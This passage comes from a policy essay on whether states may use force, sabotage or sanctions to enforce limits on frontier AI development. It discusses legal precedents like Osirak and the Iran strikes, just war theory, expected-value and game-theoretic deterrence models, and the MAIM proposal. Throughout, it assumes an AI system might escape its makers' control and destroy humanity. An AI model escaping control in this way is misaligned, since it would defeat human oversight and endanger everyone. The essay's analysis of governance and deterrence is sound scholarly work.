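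Lawyers now treat this as an example of necessity, a plea that excuses a state for breaking an obligation when doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea doesn't require another state to have attacked or broken a promise, so it could in principle apply in all three invented cases. But the tanker had no one aboard, lay outside any country's territory and was already leaking. The plea fails if the act would seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and it can't excuse a breach of a peremptory rule such as the ban on aggression. It might excuse a member for disabling an abandoned server in orbit, but it is very unlikely to excuse bombing a staffed building in another country.

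### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel called the raid self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and considered itself at war with Israel. It said it struck when it did because Iraq was about to load the reactor with fuel, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A coalition enforcing AI limits could similarly argue for striking a facility early, before model weights are copied elsewhere.

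Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty or accepted inspections of its main nuclear site. It called on Israel to open its facilities to inspectors and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States had voted for the resolution because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation left room for a later strike if diplomacy had clearly failed.

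The raid may also have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has used Iraqi sources to argue that the country had been drifting towards a bomb without a firm programme, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret, with far more staff and money. Supporters of the raid answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both views may be right, since the attack could have delayed Iraq and also convinced its government that it needed a bomb.

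A later Israeli strike drew much less reaction. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that international inspectors subsequently judged very likely to have been a reactor. The Security Council did nothing, and few governments complained. But Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, and governments that say nothing about an unclaimed raid haven't necessarily accepted that it was lawful.

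### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked nuclear and military sites across Iran, and nine days later American aircraft bombed three of the nuclear sites. Israel called Iran's nuclear programme an imminent threat to its existence. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence and wanted to stop Iran from acquiring and using a nuclear weapon.

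Iran was in a similar position to the state in the breach case. The day before Israel attacked, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had declared that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had concluded in March that Iran was not building one. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the first strikes, which makes it hard to argue that force was a last resort.

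Some lawyers defend Israel's strikes as part of a conflict that was already under way, an argument the coalition would lack. Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024 and had supplied weapons to groups that attacked it. Others answer that an eight-month pause had ended any right to respond to those missiles. G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia and China condemned the attack. Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

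Trump said in June 2025 that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Trump again spoke of removing imminent threats. Either the first strikes achieved less than he claimed, or he was using "imminent" loosely. In either case, the example gives little reason to expect that a single raid would stop AI development, since a government can buy or build new chips more easily than it can replace a buried enrichment plant.

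These episodes show that powerful states sometimes use preventive force and avoid punishment, but not that the law permits it. The governments involved described their actions as self-defence against an imminent attack, which suggests they did not expect others to accept prevention as a justification.

### How the law treats data centres as targets

Iran answered the 2026 attack with missiles and drones against several of its neighbours. On 1 March its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged afterwards. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

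All this happened during a war, so it is no precedent for bombing a data centre in peacetime. The law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* therefore examines only whether the buildings were lawful targets, not whether Iran had any right to use force against its neighbours.

A building is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that stores intelligence or runs targeting software for an army passes this test. According to Just Security, a centre that only trained a language model before the fighting began is not a lawful target unless the armed forces are using it or plan to. If in doubt, the attacker should presume that the building is civilian.

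This test fits the fear of superintelligence badly. Suppose the coalition was already lawfully at war with the state in the breach case. The coalition fears that the new system could escape control and kill everyone, but that danger doesn't contribute to the state's war effort. The data centre would become a lawful target only if the army used it or planned to use it. Coalition lawyers could look for evidence of such use or plans, since few governments would spend that much on a powerful AI system without letting their armed forces use it.

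Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to identify that role before striking. Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using the three centres, and says the strikes were unlawful if no army was using them. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* later reported that the attacks had knocked American military capabilities offline, but gave no evidence.

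Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that such a building is a military target as a whole, so an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside it as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them and try to spare them. Moffet and Travers conclude that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. They mention a 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg that took down 3.6 million web pages. Their conclusion seems too broad for a centre that serves only an army, but it is persuasive for a commercial cloud on which hospitals and waterworks depend. The secret site in the breach case has few outside customers, so the main civilian harm from bombing it would be to the people inside and nearby.

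### The CNAS report on China

The idea of striking AI facilities has spread beyond people who fear extinction. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), considers what the United States should do as it and China approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. It recommends, among other things, that American officials hold an exercise to work out in what circumstances and how they might keep China from building AGI.

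The report lists sabotage among the options for whichever country is behind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Bombs and missiles come last, and TechRadar quotes his warning that they would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

The report considers what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed. It makes no prediction about whether AGI will arrive, although both outlets present it as assuming that AGI is inevitable. It also says that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, that China's AI researchers are less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, and that there may be no way to observe the moment it arrives. Each of these points weakens the argument for a strike. The last does so because a government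 that can't tell whether AGI exists can hardly claim that an attack using it is imminent.

Unlike the invented cases, Stokes's report also has no common limit for China to break, and the United States would continue to pursue AGI itself. A strike would therefore be a response to a rival's growing power, which Grotius and Vattel both thought was not enough to justify war. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reason. It is hard to see why not, unless one government is so much more dangerous than the other that it can't claim the same right.

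The Chinese newspaper Global Times responded angrily in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, calling talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". This is an exaggeration, since a think tank that recommends an exercise has not threatened anyone. But the newspaper also raised an objection that would apply no matter who made it, which is that if a government can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, none of them will be safe.

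### MIRI's defensive coalition

MIRI wants military force used to protect a limit that would bind everyone, including the United States and China. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed agreement to a defensive military alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Churchill had condemned Soviet communism for decades but sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI thinks Washington and Beijing could cooperate in the same way if they came to see superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis.

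The comparison is meant to explain why states would accept such a burdensome agreement, but it also has implications for the use of force. MIRI contrasts a coalition with an alliance such as NATO, which mainly tries to deter attacks. MIRI argues that some governments and companies will believe so strongly in the rewards of superintelligence that nobody can deter them, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to build it.

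MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. It expects the danger to become clearer with time, and suggests thinking of a powerful AI system as a hostile foreign country. But the historical coalitions it cites fought enemies that had already invaded other countries, and their members did not dispute that Hitler was dangerous while his armies were in France. An AI coalition would be acting against a system that doesn't exist yet and whose danger experts dispute, and its bombs would fall on employees of a government or company that had attacked nobody.

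The word "defensive" also doesn't settle whether a strike is legal. A state may use force to defend others only if they are victims of an armed attack, so sixty states that haven't been attacked have no more right to strike than one does. The number of members still matters, because if countries with opposed interests all examine the evidence and agree that a training run is dangerous, their judgment is more credible than a single rival's. The target is also less likely to find powerful allies who will retaliate for it.

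### Just cause and the problem of prevention

Law and ethics can differ here. If a strike were the only way to save humanity, few people would oppose it because Article 51 requires an "armed attack". Under just war theory, the main Western tradition on the ethics of war, an attacker must have a just cause, force must be necessary and a last resort, and the good it does must be proportionate to the harm. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues borrows several of these conditions for its Protective Actions.

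The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may attack first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. His example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had sent away UN peacekeepers, massed troops in the Sinai desert and closed a strait to Israeli ships. He rejected wars fought merely to stop a neighbour from becoming stronger, because power shifts constantly and states that fought over every shift would rarely be at peace.

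In a 2004 article, the legal philosopher David Luban reached a similar conclusion by asking what would happen if every state followed the same rule. If a state could attack whenever it reasonably feared a future threat, its rival could reasonably fear that attack and strike first, so both would have a right to start the same war. Luban made an exception for what he called rogue states, which combine militarism, a violent ideology and a record of aggression with a growing ability to do harm. As far as anyone knows, the three invented states have only the growing ability to do harm.

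Both arguments assume that the danger depends on a decision the enemy has not yet made. A government with a large army, for example, may never use it. The assumption holds less well for an AI system that could escape its makers' control. If training such a system is itself dangerous, the government has already made the dangerous decision and is acting on it for as long as the run continues. Stopping the run is then closer to ending a present danger than to preventing a possible future one.

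Fear of losing control of an AI system is a better just cause for military force than fear of a rival's power, if the evidence for it is good enough. How much better depends on when the harm would come. If the system is safe until someone connects it to the internet or gives it control of weapons, the government still has to decide whether to allow that, and other states can try to influence the decision.

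### Necessity and last resort

Last resort requires that nothing less harmful has a reasonable chance of working, so a coalition doesn't have to try hopeless alternatives. In the breach case, the members would at least have to offer inspectors from a neutral country and wait long enough for an answer. They also can't create the emergency themselves. If they knew about the run on its tenth day and did nothing until the ninetieth, the lack of time for diplomacy would be partly their own fault.

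Necessity also applies to the choice of target. The run needs a great deal of electricity, and large transformers can take more than a year to replace. Destroying a transformer yard at night might stop the run as surely as destroying the chips, with far fewer deaths. But if the same yard supplies a town, the members would also cut power to homes and perhaps a hospital.

A state that fears a rival's lead more than an accident may have an alternative to striking AI facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the dangerous race towards AGI on the belief that whoever gets there first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict. A state that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would find it hard to claim that bombing was its last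 resort. Resilience is less useful against a superintelligence that might kill everyone, because nobody would survive to recover.

### The people in the building

A strike on a working data centre would probably kill some of the staff. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that killing someone in defence is permissible only if that person is liable, meaning that they are morally responsible for an unjust threat and so aren't wronged by being killed to stop it. In his view, soldiers aren't liable just because they are soldiers. He therefore finds preventive war especially hard to justify, since most of the soldiers it kills have not yet done anything wrong and may know nothing about their government's plans.

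Liability in his sense doesn't require malice. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because the driver chose an activity that he knew could endanger others. On this view, the scientists who designed the run could be liable even if they thought it was safe, as long as it did threaten others. Critics think this is too harsh on the driver, who only did what most people do every day. That objection is weaker for a scientist who had read the warnings and helped to hide the site.

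The same building also contains cleaners, electricians and guards, some of whom may not know what the computers are for. Their deaths would be a side effect of destroying the chips, and the members would have to show that stopping the run was important enough to justify those deaths. The members could warn everyone to leave an hour before the attack, much as Yudkowsky would warn the government first, but that would give someone enough time to take the latest copy of the weights out of the building.

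### Proportionality: an invented calculation

A strike can meet all these conditions and still do more harm than good. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that a training run has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, and that a strike would avert that catastrophe 30 per cent of the time. The number of lives the strike saves, in expectation, is:

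0.05 × 0.30 × 8 billion = 120 million

Suppose also that the strike has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people:

0.02 × 1 billion = 20 million

The strike then saves 100 million more lives than it takes, in expectation. But if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.5 per cent, the strike saves 12 million lives and still takes 20 million. It saves more lives than it takes only if the chance is above about 0.83 per cent.

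The other figures matter as much. In the exit case the target has nuclear weapons, and the chance of a terrible war might be 15 per cent instead of 2. The strike would then cause 150 million expected deaths, more than the 120 million it would prevent even at the higher risk of catastrophe. And if the state could rebuild within two years, or another country would make the same mistake a year later, the strike might only postpone many of the deaths it is meant to prevent.

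The calculation also compares the strike only with doing nothing. If malware had a 25 per cent chance of averting the catastrophe and no risk of starting a major war, it would save 100 million lives in expectation, the same net number as the strike. The members would then have no reason to bomb before trying malware.

### Why the numbers do not settle it

Nobody knows the true figures. No one has ever trained a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to show how often this ends in disaster. Thoughtful experts could defend 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and the strike is right only on the higher estimate. As with Vattel's rule, a government that wants a pretext can choose that one. The estimates of escalation are no firmer, because they depend on how a frightened government would react to something that has never happened.

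Expected death counts also leave out who dies and why. The two hundred people in the data centre barely affect the calculation, since they are a tiny fraction of 100 million. But a strike would almost certainly kill them to prevent a catastrophe that most likely would never have happened. Many of the billion people who might die in the war would live in countries that had no part in the dispute. Most people think it is worse to kill bystanders than to fail to save others, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five. On this view, a strike is justified only if it can be expected to save many more lives than it takes.

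Defenders of a strike can answer that such limits must give way when survival is at stake. Walzer thought that Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War could be defended while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to fight back. He called this a supreme emergency, and insisted that the danger be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Human extinction is horrifying enough, but a 5 per cent chance of it is harder to call imminent, even though few people would willingly take a 5 per cent risk of dying.

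The same calculation would also justify a strike by any rival that believed its own estimates. If ten governments each at some point judged a foreign training run too dangerous and ordered a strike with a 2 per cent chance of starting the terrible war, the chance that at least one of them would start it is about 18 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. The benefits add up too, but only if the governments are right about the danger, while the risk of war exists even if every run was harmless. A government deciding whether to strike therefore has to consider how many others will cite its example, and how good their evidence will be.

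## Whether threats of enforcement would work

A government that threatens a strike usually hopes never to carry it out. If the target gives way, the training run stops and nobody dies. If the target refuses, the government must either carry out a harmful strike or reveal that it was bluffing.

The chance of success affects whether coercion is legitimate, because the usual justification for enforcing an AI development limit is that it will prevent a dangerous system. An embargo that ruins ordinary businesses but doesn't stop the training run can't be justified in this way. Just war theory similarly requires a reasonable prospect of success before a state goes to war. But likely success isn't enough to make coercion legitimate, since Carla may be sure of getting Anna's money and still have no right to take it.

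A penalty that can't change the target's behaviour might still discourage others. In the breach case, members might keep sanctions in place after the run has finished to deter other governments from cheating. But people in one country would then suffer for the sake of an effect on others, and the members would need good evidence that the effect is real.

### When restraint pays for itself

Enforcement is easiest when states already have reason to comply. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple test. Suppose two rival states decide each year whether to keep to the cap. A state's payoff for the year is:

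- R (reward) if both comply
- T (temptation) if it exceeds the cap while the other complies
- P (punishment) if both exceed it
- something worse than P if it complies alone

Textbooks often use payoffs of T = 5 for cheating while the other state complies, R = 3 each if both comply, P = 1 each if both cheat, and 0 for complying alone. If the states play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

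If they play every year, each can respond to what the other did. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and never complies again after that. A state that always complies gets 3 a year, while a cheat gets 5 once and then 1 a year. The comparison depends on δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the game will continue. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

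R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers above, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.9 gets a total of 30 from complying and 14 from cheating. With a δ of 0.4 it gets 5 from complying and about 5.7 from cheating, so it cheats.

On these assumptions, an agreement can hold without a common authority, because each state complies in order to keep the other cooperating. But each must detect cheating quickly. If a state takes two years to discover its rival's secret training run, the rival receives the payoff of 5 twice, and the minimum δ rises to about 0.71.

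The penalty is also awkward for AI, because the rival punishes the cheat by starting large training runs of its own, which the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that thinks such runs could kill everyone may be unwilling to do this, and a cheat that knows this has less to fear.

### If one breach could decide everything

The test assumes that the cheat's rival will still be able to respond the following year. A superintelligence might give its owner such a large military and economic lead that the rival no longer could. Suppose a cheat has a chance q of winning decisively in this way, after which it gets T every year. The condition then becomes

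δ ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − q)(T − P)]

If q is 0.2, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.625. If q is 0.5, δ would have to be 1, so even a very patient government would cheat if it discounted the future at all, because the benefits of a decisive win would last for as long as it cared about.

The same possibility also makes an agreement harder to reach. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley considers a weaker bargain in which the United States and China would only warn each other of large training runs. He points out that if a big enough lead brings a lasting advantage, the state that is behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to accept it.

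It is uncertain whether a lead would be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* gives several reasons for doubt. Progress may be gradual enough for a rival to stay close behind, the rival might steal the leading model, and it could probably protect enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. There is some historical support for this doubt, since the United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But an AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, might speed up the research that produces its successor.

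Compliance depends on what governments believe. A government convinced that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control and kill everyone expects to gain nothing by cheating, so for it T is lower than R. Threats are needed mainly for governments that think they could control the system and gain from it, but these governments are also the most likely to regard the threat as a trick to keep them from winning.

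### The arithmetic of deterrence

Members can add penalties to make cheating less attractive. Let p be the probability that they detect a breach, and e the probability that they enforce the agreement once they have detected it. Let G be what the cheat gains if it gets away with it, and L what it loses if it doesn't. Enforcement happens with probability p × e, and for now suppose that it also wipes out the gain. Compliance pays when

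p·e·L > (1 − p·e)·G

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.5, members punish 40 per cent of breaches. The condition is then 0.4L > 0.6G, so the loss must be more than 1.5 times the gain.

Sanctions often leave a state with what it gained by breaking the limit. In the three invented cases, the training run takes a hundred days, and a state that finishes it keeps the model however long the sanctions last. Sanctions then deter only if p·e·L > G, which with the same probabilities means the loss must be more than 2.5 times the gain. A measure that stops the run, such as withholding chips the developer still needs, can therefore deter with a smaller penalty than one that only hurts the state afterwards.

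False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. Suppose members punish a cheat 40 per cent of the time and wrongly punish a compliant state 10 per cent of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points, so the loss from punishment must be more than about 3.3 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Good evidence therefore strengthens deterrence as well as making enforcement fairer to the accused.

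In these formulas, a government that complies loses nothing unless it is punished by mistake. But the government in the exit case believes that complying is itself dangerous because a rival is catching up. Proof that the rival had stopped might change its mind even if a bigger penalty did not. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own, and slow specified work when those signs appear.

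### How likely detection is

Nobody has measured p for an AI development limit, because no such limit exists. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules about what data centres compute if the rules took effect today, but could after about five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

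The main difficulty is that satellites and spies can find large buildings and power lines but can't reliably reveal what the chips inside are doing. Harack and colleagues suggest fitting data centres with purpose-built monitoring hardware and building a separate data centre, checked by all sides, where a state's records could be tested without showing them to its rivals. The scheme needs the cooperation of the state under inspection, so it would do more to reassure honest members than to expose a government that keeps a site secret.

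Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think no new technology is necessary to check compliance with a slowdown. They would have the US and China place inspectors in each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings, staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. To look for hidden projects, auditors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each side had declared. Companies would have few secrets left from a rival state, but Choussat and Khoja argue that they have few now, since a determined government can already steal them.

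Their title concedes that the main obstacle is political. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests. Inspectors with free access to an AI company would see far more than a team examining a suspected test site, and some of it would have military value.

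p also depends on which breach the members want to detect. It is close to 1 for a refusal to admit inspectors, as long as somebody knows which site to ask to inspect. Without an informant like the engineer in the breach case, a small site might go unnoticed.

### Whether anyone would enforce

Detecting a violation is of little use if the members then do nothing. Members lose trade, diplomatic goodwill or soldiers' lives when they enforce the limits, and each of the fifty-nine other members would rather somebody else did it. A company that loses a large customer will also lobby its government for an exception. A rule that penalises members for continuing to sell chips helps, but the members have to enforce that rule as well.

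Nuclear weapons lower e much further. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a threat to attack a nuclear power's AI projects is not credible because that power can threaten the attacker in return. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a cyberattack that did enough damage with a nuclear strike. A government considering an attack on American data centres would have to decide whether an uncertain future danger was worse than a nuclear war now.

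Suppose that in the exit case e falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while p stays at 0.8. Members then punish only 8 per cent of breaches, and the loss must be 11.5 times the gain to deter a breach. Measures short of force are more credible, and the United States has restricted chip sales to nuclear-armed China for years. But these measures do less damage. Members would probably impose only penalties that are too small to deter a nuclear power.

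A threat that isn't fully carried out can still achieve something. In 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared air strikes, then accepted a deal under which Syria joined the chemical weapons ban and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. His critics thought he had taught other governments to ignore American threats, while his defenders answered that the threat had removed most of an arsenal without air strikes. But Syria had kept some of its weapons, and in April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than eighty people.

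### Managing breaches or punishing them

Perhaps members should spend less effort on threats. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep their treaties because they negotiated them to suit their own interests. Most breaches, in their view, come from vague wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, or the time it takes to change an economy. Penalties don't solve these problems. The better response is to clarify the rules, require regular reports, settle disputes and help struggling governments.

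Many breaches of an AI agreement would probably result from limited capacity or unclear rules. A small member might host rented chips without having the staff to meter their use. Two governments might honestly disagree about whether linked training runs count as one. Bombing or embargoing a country would be absurd when a few trained inspectors or a clearer definition would fix the problem.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may show only that most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Every state would comply with a cap of 10³⁵ FLOP on training runs, since nobody could come near it, but that wouldn't show whether states would comply with a cap that stopped the leading developers. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting. If T in the repeated game rises from 5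 to 9, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and states with a δ between those values would keep the shallow agreement but break the deep one unless the penalty also grows.

Both sides can cite treaties as evidence. In the mid-1990s Russia and several of its neighbours reported that they couldn't meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals. The other parties gave them money and advice, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and tolerated the delay. Russia closed its production lines in 2000. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and technical help would not have stopped a government that wanted to break it.

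A cap on frontier training is deep in this sense, at least for the few states that could exceed it. It would be shallow for most other members, since they have no developer anywhere near the limit, although registering chips might still strain their civil services. Members could therefore rely on help and clarification for most countries and keep penalties for deliberate breaches by capable ones. They would need to tell deliberate breaches from those caused by a lack of capacity. Offering help is a fairly easy way to do this, because a government that merely lacks inspectors has little reason to refuse.

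### How often sanctions succeed

The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott produced the most influential count of how often sanctions succeed. The 1990 edition of their study covered 115 cases since 1914. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. Forty cases, about a third, met that standard.

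Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the forty cases, out of 115, that had been counted as successes for economic sanctions. He accepted five, or about 4 per cent of the 115. In his judgment, force had settled eighteen of the forty, eight showed no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Pape thought sanctions fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, modern governments find substitutes for what they can't import, and rulers shift the hardship onto groups without power.

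Elliott defended the original count, largely because sanctions can contribute to a result they don't produce alone. Pape held to his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). They were partly answering different questions. Pape was asking what sanctions can achieve on their own, so he was right to set aside cases decided by force. A coalition that plans to combine sanctions with other pressure may learn more from the original, higher count, but it can't then credit the sanctions with the whole result.

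Later data are closer to Hufbauer's figure. The Global Sanctions Data Base rates each stated goal separately, relying partly on what governments and the United Nations said about the outcome. The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions had at least partly achieved about half of these goals, and had completely achieved about 35 per cent. Governments like to call their own policies successful, so the true rates may be lower. Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues found in *The global sanctions data base* that the success rate rose until 1995 and has fallen since.

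Counts like these also miss threats that worked. A government that gives in when threatened never appears in a list of sanctions imposed, so the list contains mostly the more stubborn targets. The New York Times cites another database, covering cases up to 2005, in which the overall success rate is higher once threats are included. An AI agreement would depend mainly on deterring breaches, so the record of threats is more relevant to it than the record of embargoes.

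Excluded states can also turn to other partners. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, studied the sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They estimated that Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with other countries. It also became cheaper for Russia to trade with China, India and Turkey, possibly by enough to offset the loss. They urge caution about these estimates. Advanced chips are harder to replace than most goods because so few factories make them, but excluded states could still buy them if one large producer did not join the embargo.

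A chip embargo differs from most of the measures in these counts. Pape defined economic sanctions as attempts to change a government's mind by making its whole economy poorer. He treated strategic embargoes separately, because they withhold particular goods to delay an opponent's military progress. Withholding chips can slow a training programme even if the government never gives in, so his 4 per cent figure is not a forecast for a chip embargo. The figure is a better guide to the effect of a general trade ban on a government that believes its survival depends on AI.

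Sanctions helped bring about one agreement on technical limits. American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by about half in 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted a cap on uranium enrichment and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. A state has little reason to give in if it expects the penalty to continue anyway, so the enforcer has to make it believe both the threat and the promise to lift the penalty.

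The political scientist David Baldwin found it paradoxical that governments used sanctions more and more while scholars kept denying that they were useful. He thought the two groups were addressing different questions. Scholars ask whether sanctions work, while a government has to choose between sanctions and its other options. If the alternatives are a war and a diplomatic note, sanctions with a one-in-three chance of success may be the best choice. They would be a poor choice if patient negotiation had a better chance, and those odds offer little protection against a training run that could be fatal the first time it succeeds.

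### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think rivals will restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

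Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage will deter states from racing towards superintelligence. A state that wins the race may be able to dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system, which may then destroy them. In their view, rivals will see either outcome as a threat to their survival and sabotage the project before it is finished, starting with covert interference and moving to open attack if they must. Because large AI projects are hard to hide or protect, a state that understands this threat will expect its project to fail and won't attempt it. They believe this deterrence already exists by default between the great powers and needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of it.

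One proposal would make the standoff safer by having states tell each other which actions they would respond to and how, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. States would also agree not to fortify their projects, following the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other.

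MAIM is different from enforcing a limit on AI development. An enforcer says that the target accepted a rule and broke it, and ideally a panel or council has confirmed the breach. Under MAIM there is no shared rule, so each state attacks when it decides a rival's project is too dangerous, and the rival may do the same to it. The three invented cases would look alike under MAIM because it makes no difference whether the target promised anything. MAIM rests on the same fear of a growing power that Vattel discussed, with sabotage in place of war, and the objections to striking out of that fear apply here too.

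Hendrycks and his co-authors call an unverifiable moratorium toothless, and expect states to break treaties unless they are threatened with consequences. The repeated game gives this view some support when a single breach could be decisive, but not for shallower agreements, which states often keep for their own reasons.

### Objections to MAIM and its authors' replies

A state can't deter AI development that it can't detect. Wildeford and Delaney point out that everyone can see incoming missiles, whereas a rival might hide an AI project or spread it over many sites, and outsiders may misjudge what a visible project can do. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state can't threaten a project for crossing a line unless it can already tell when the line has been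 crossed, which is what the inspections were supposed to show.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and that security at most AI companies is lax. Security at the companies probably is lax now, but it is less likely to be lax at a secret military project, particularly once its government has read about MAIM.

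Setting red lines is harder because AI improves gradually. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that this is very late to react, and that the recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond in time.

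In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. The United States has never said how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and they infer that no rival wants to find out. Vagueness is useful there because any attack on a power grid is plainly hostile. But companies train AI models every month for ordinary commercial reasons, so a government could cross an unstated line without knowing it had done anything unusual.

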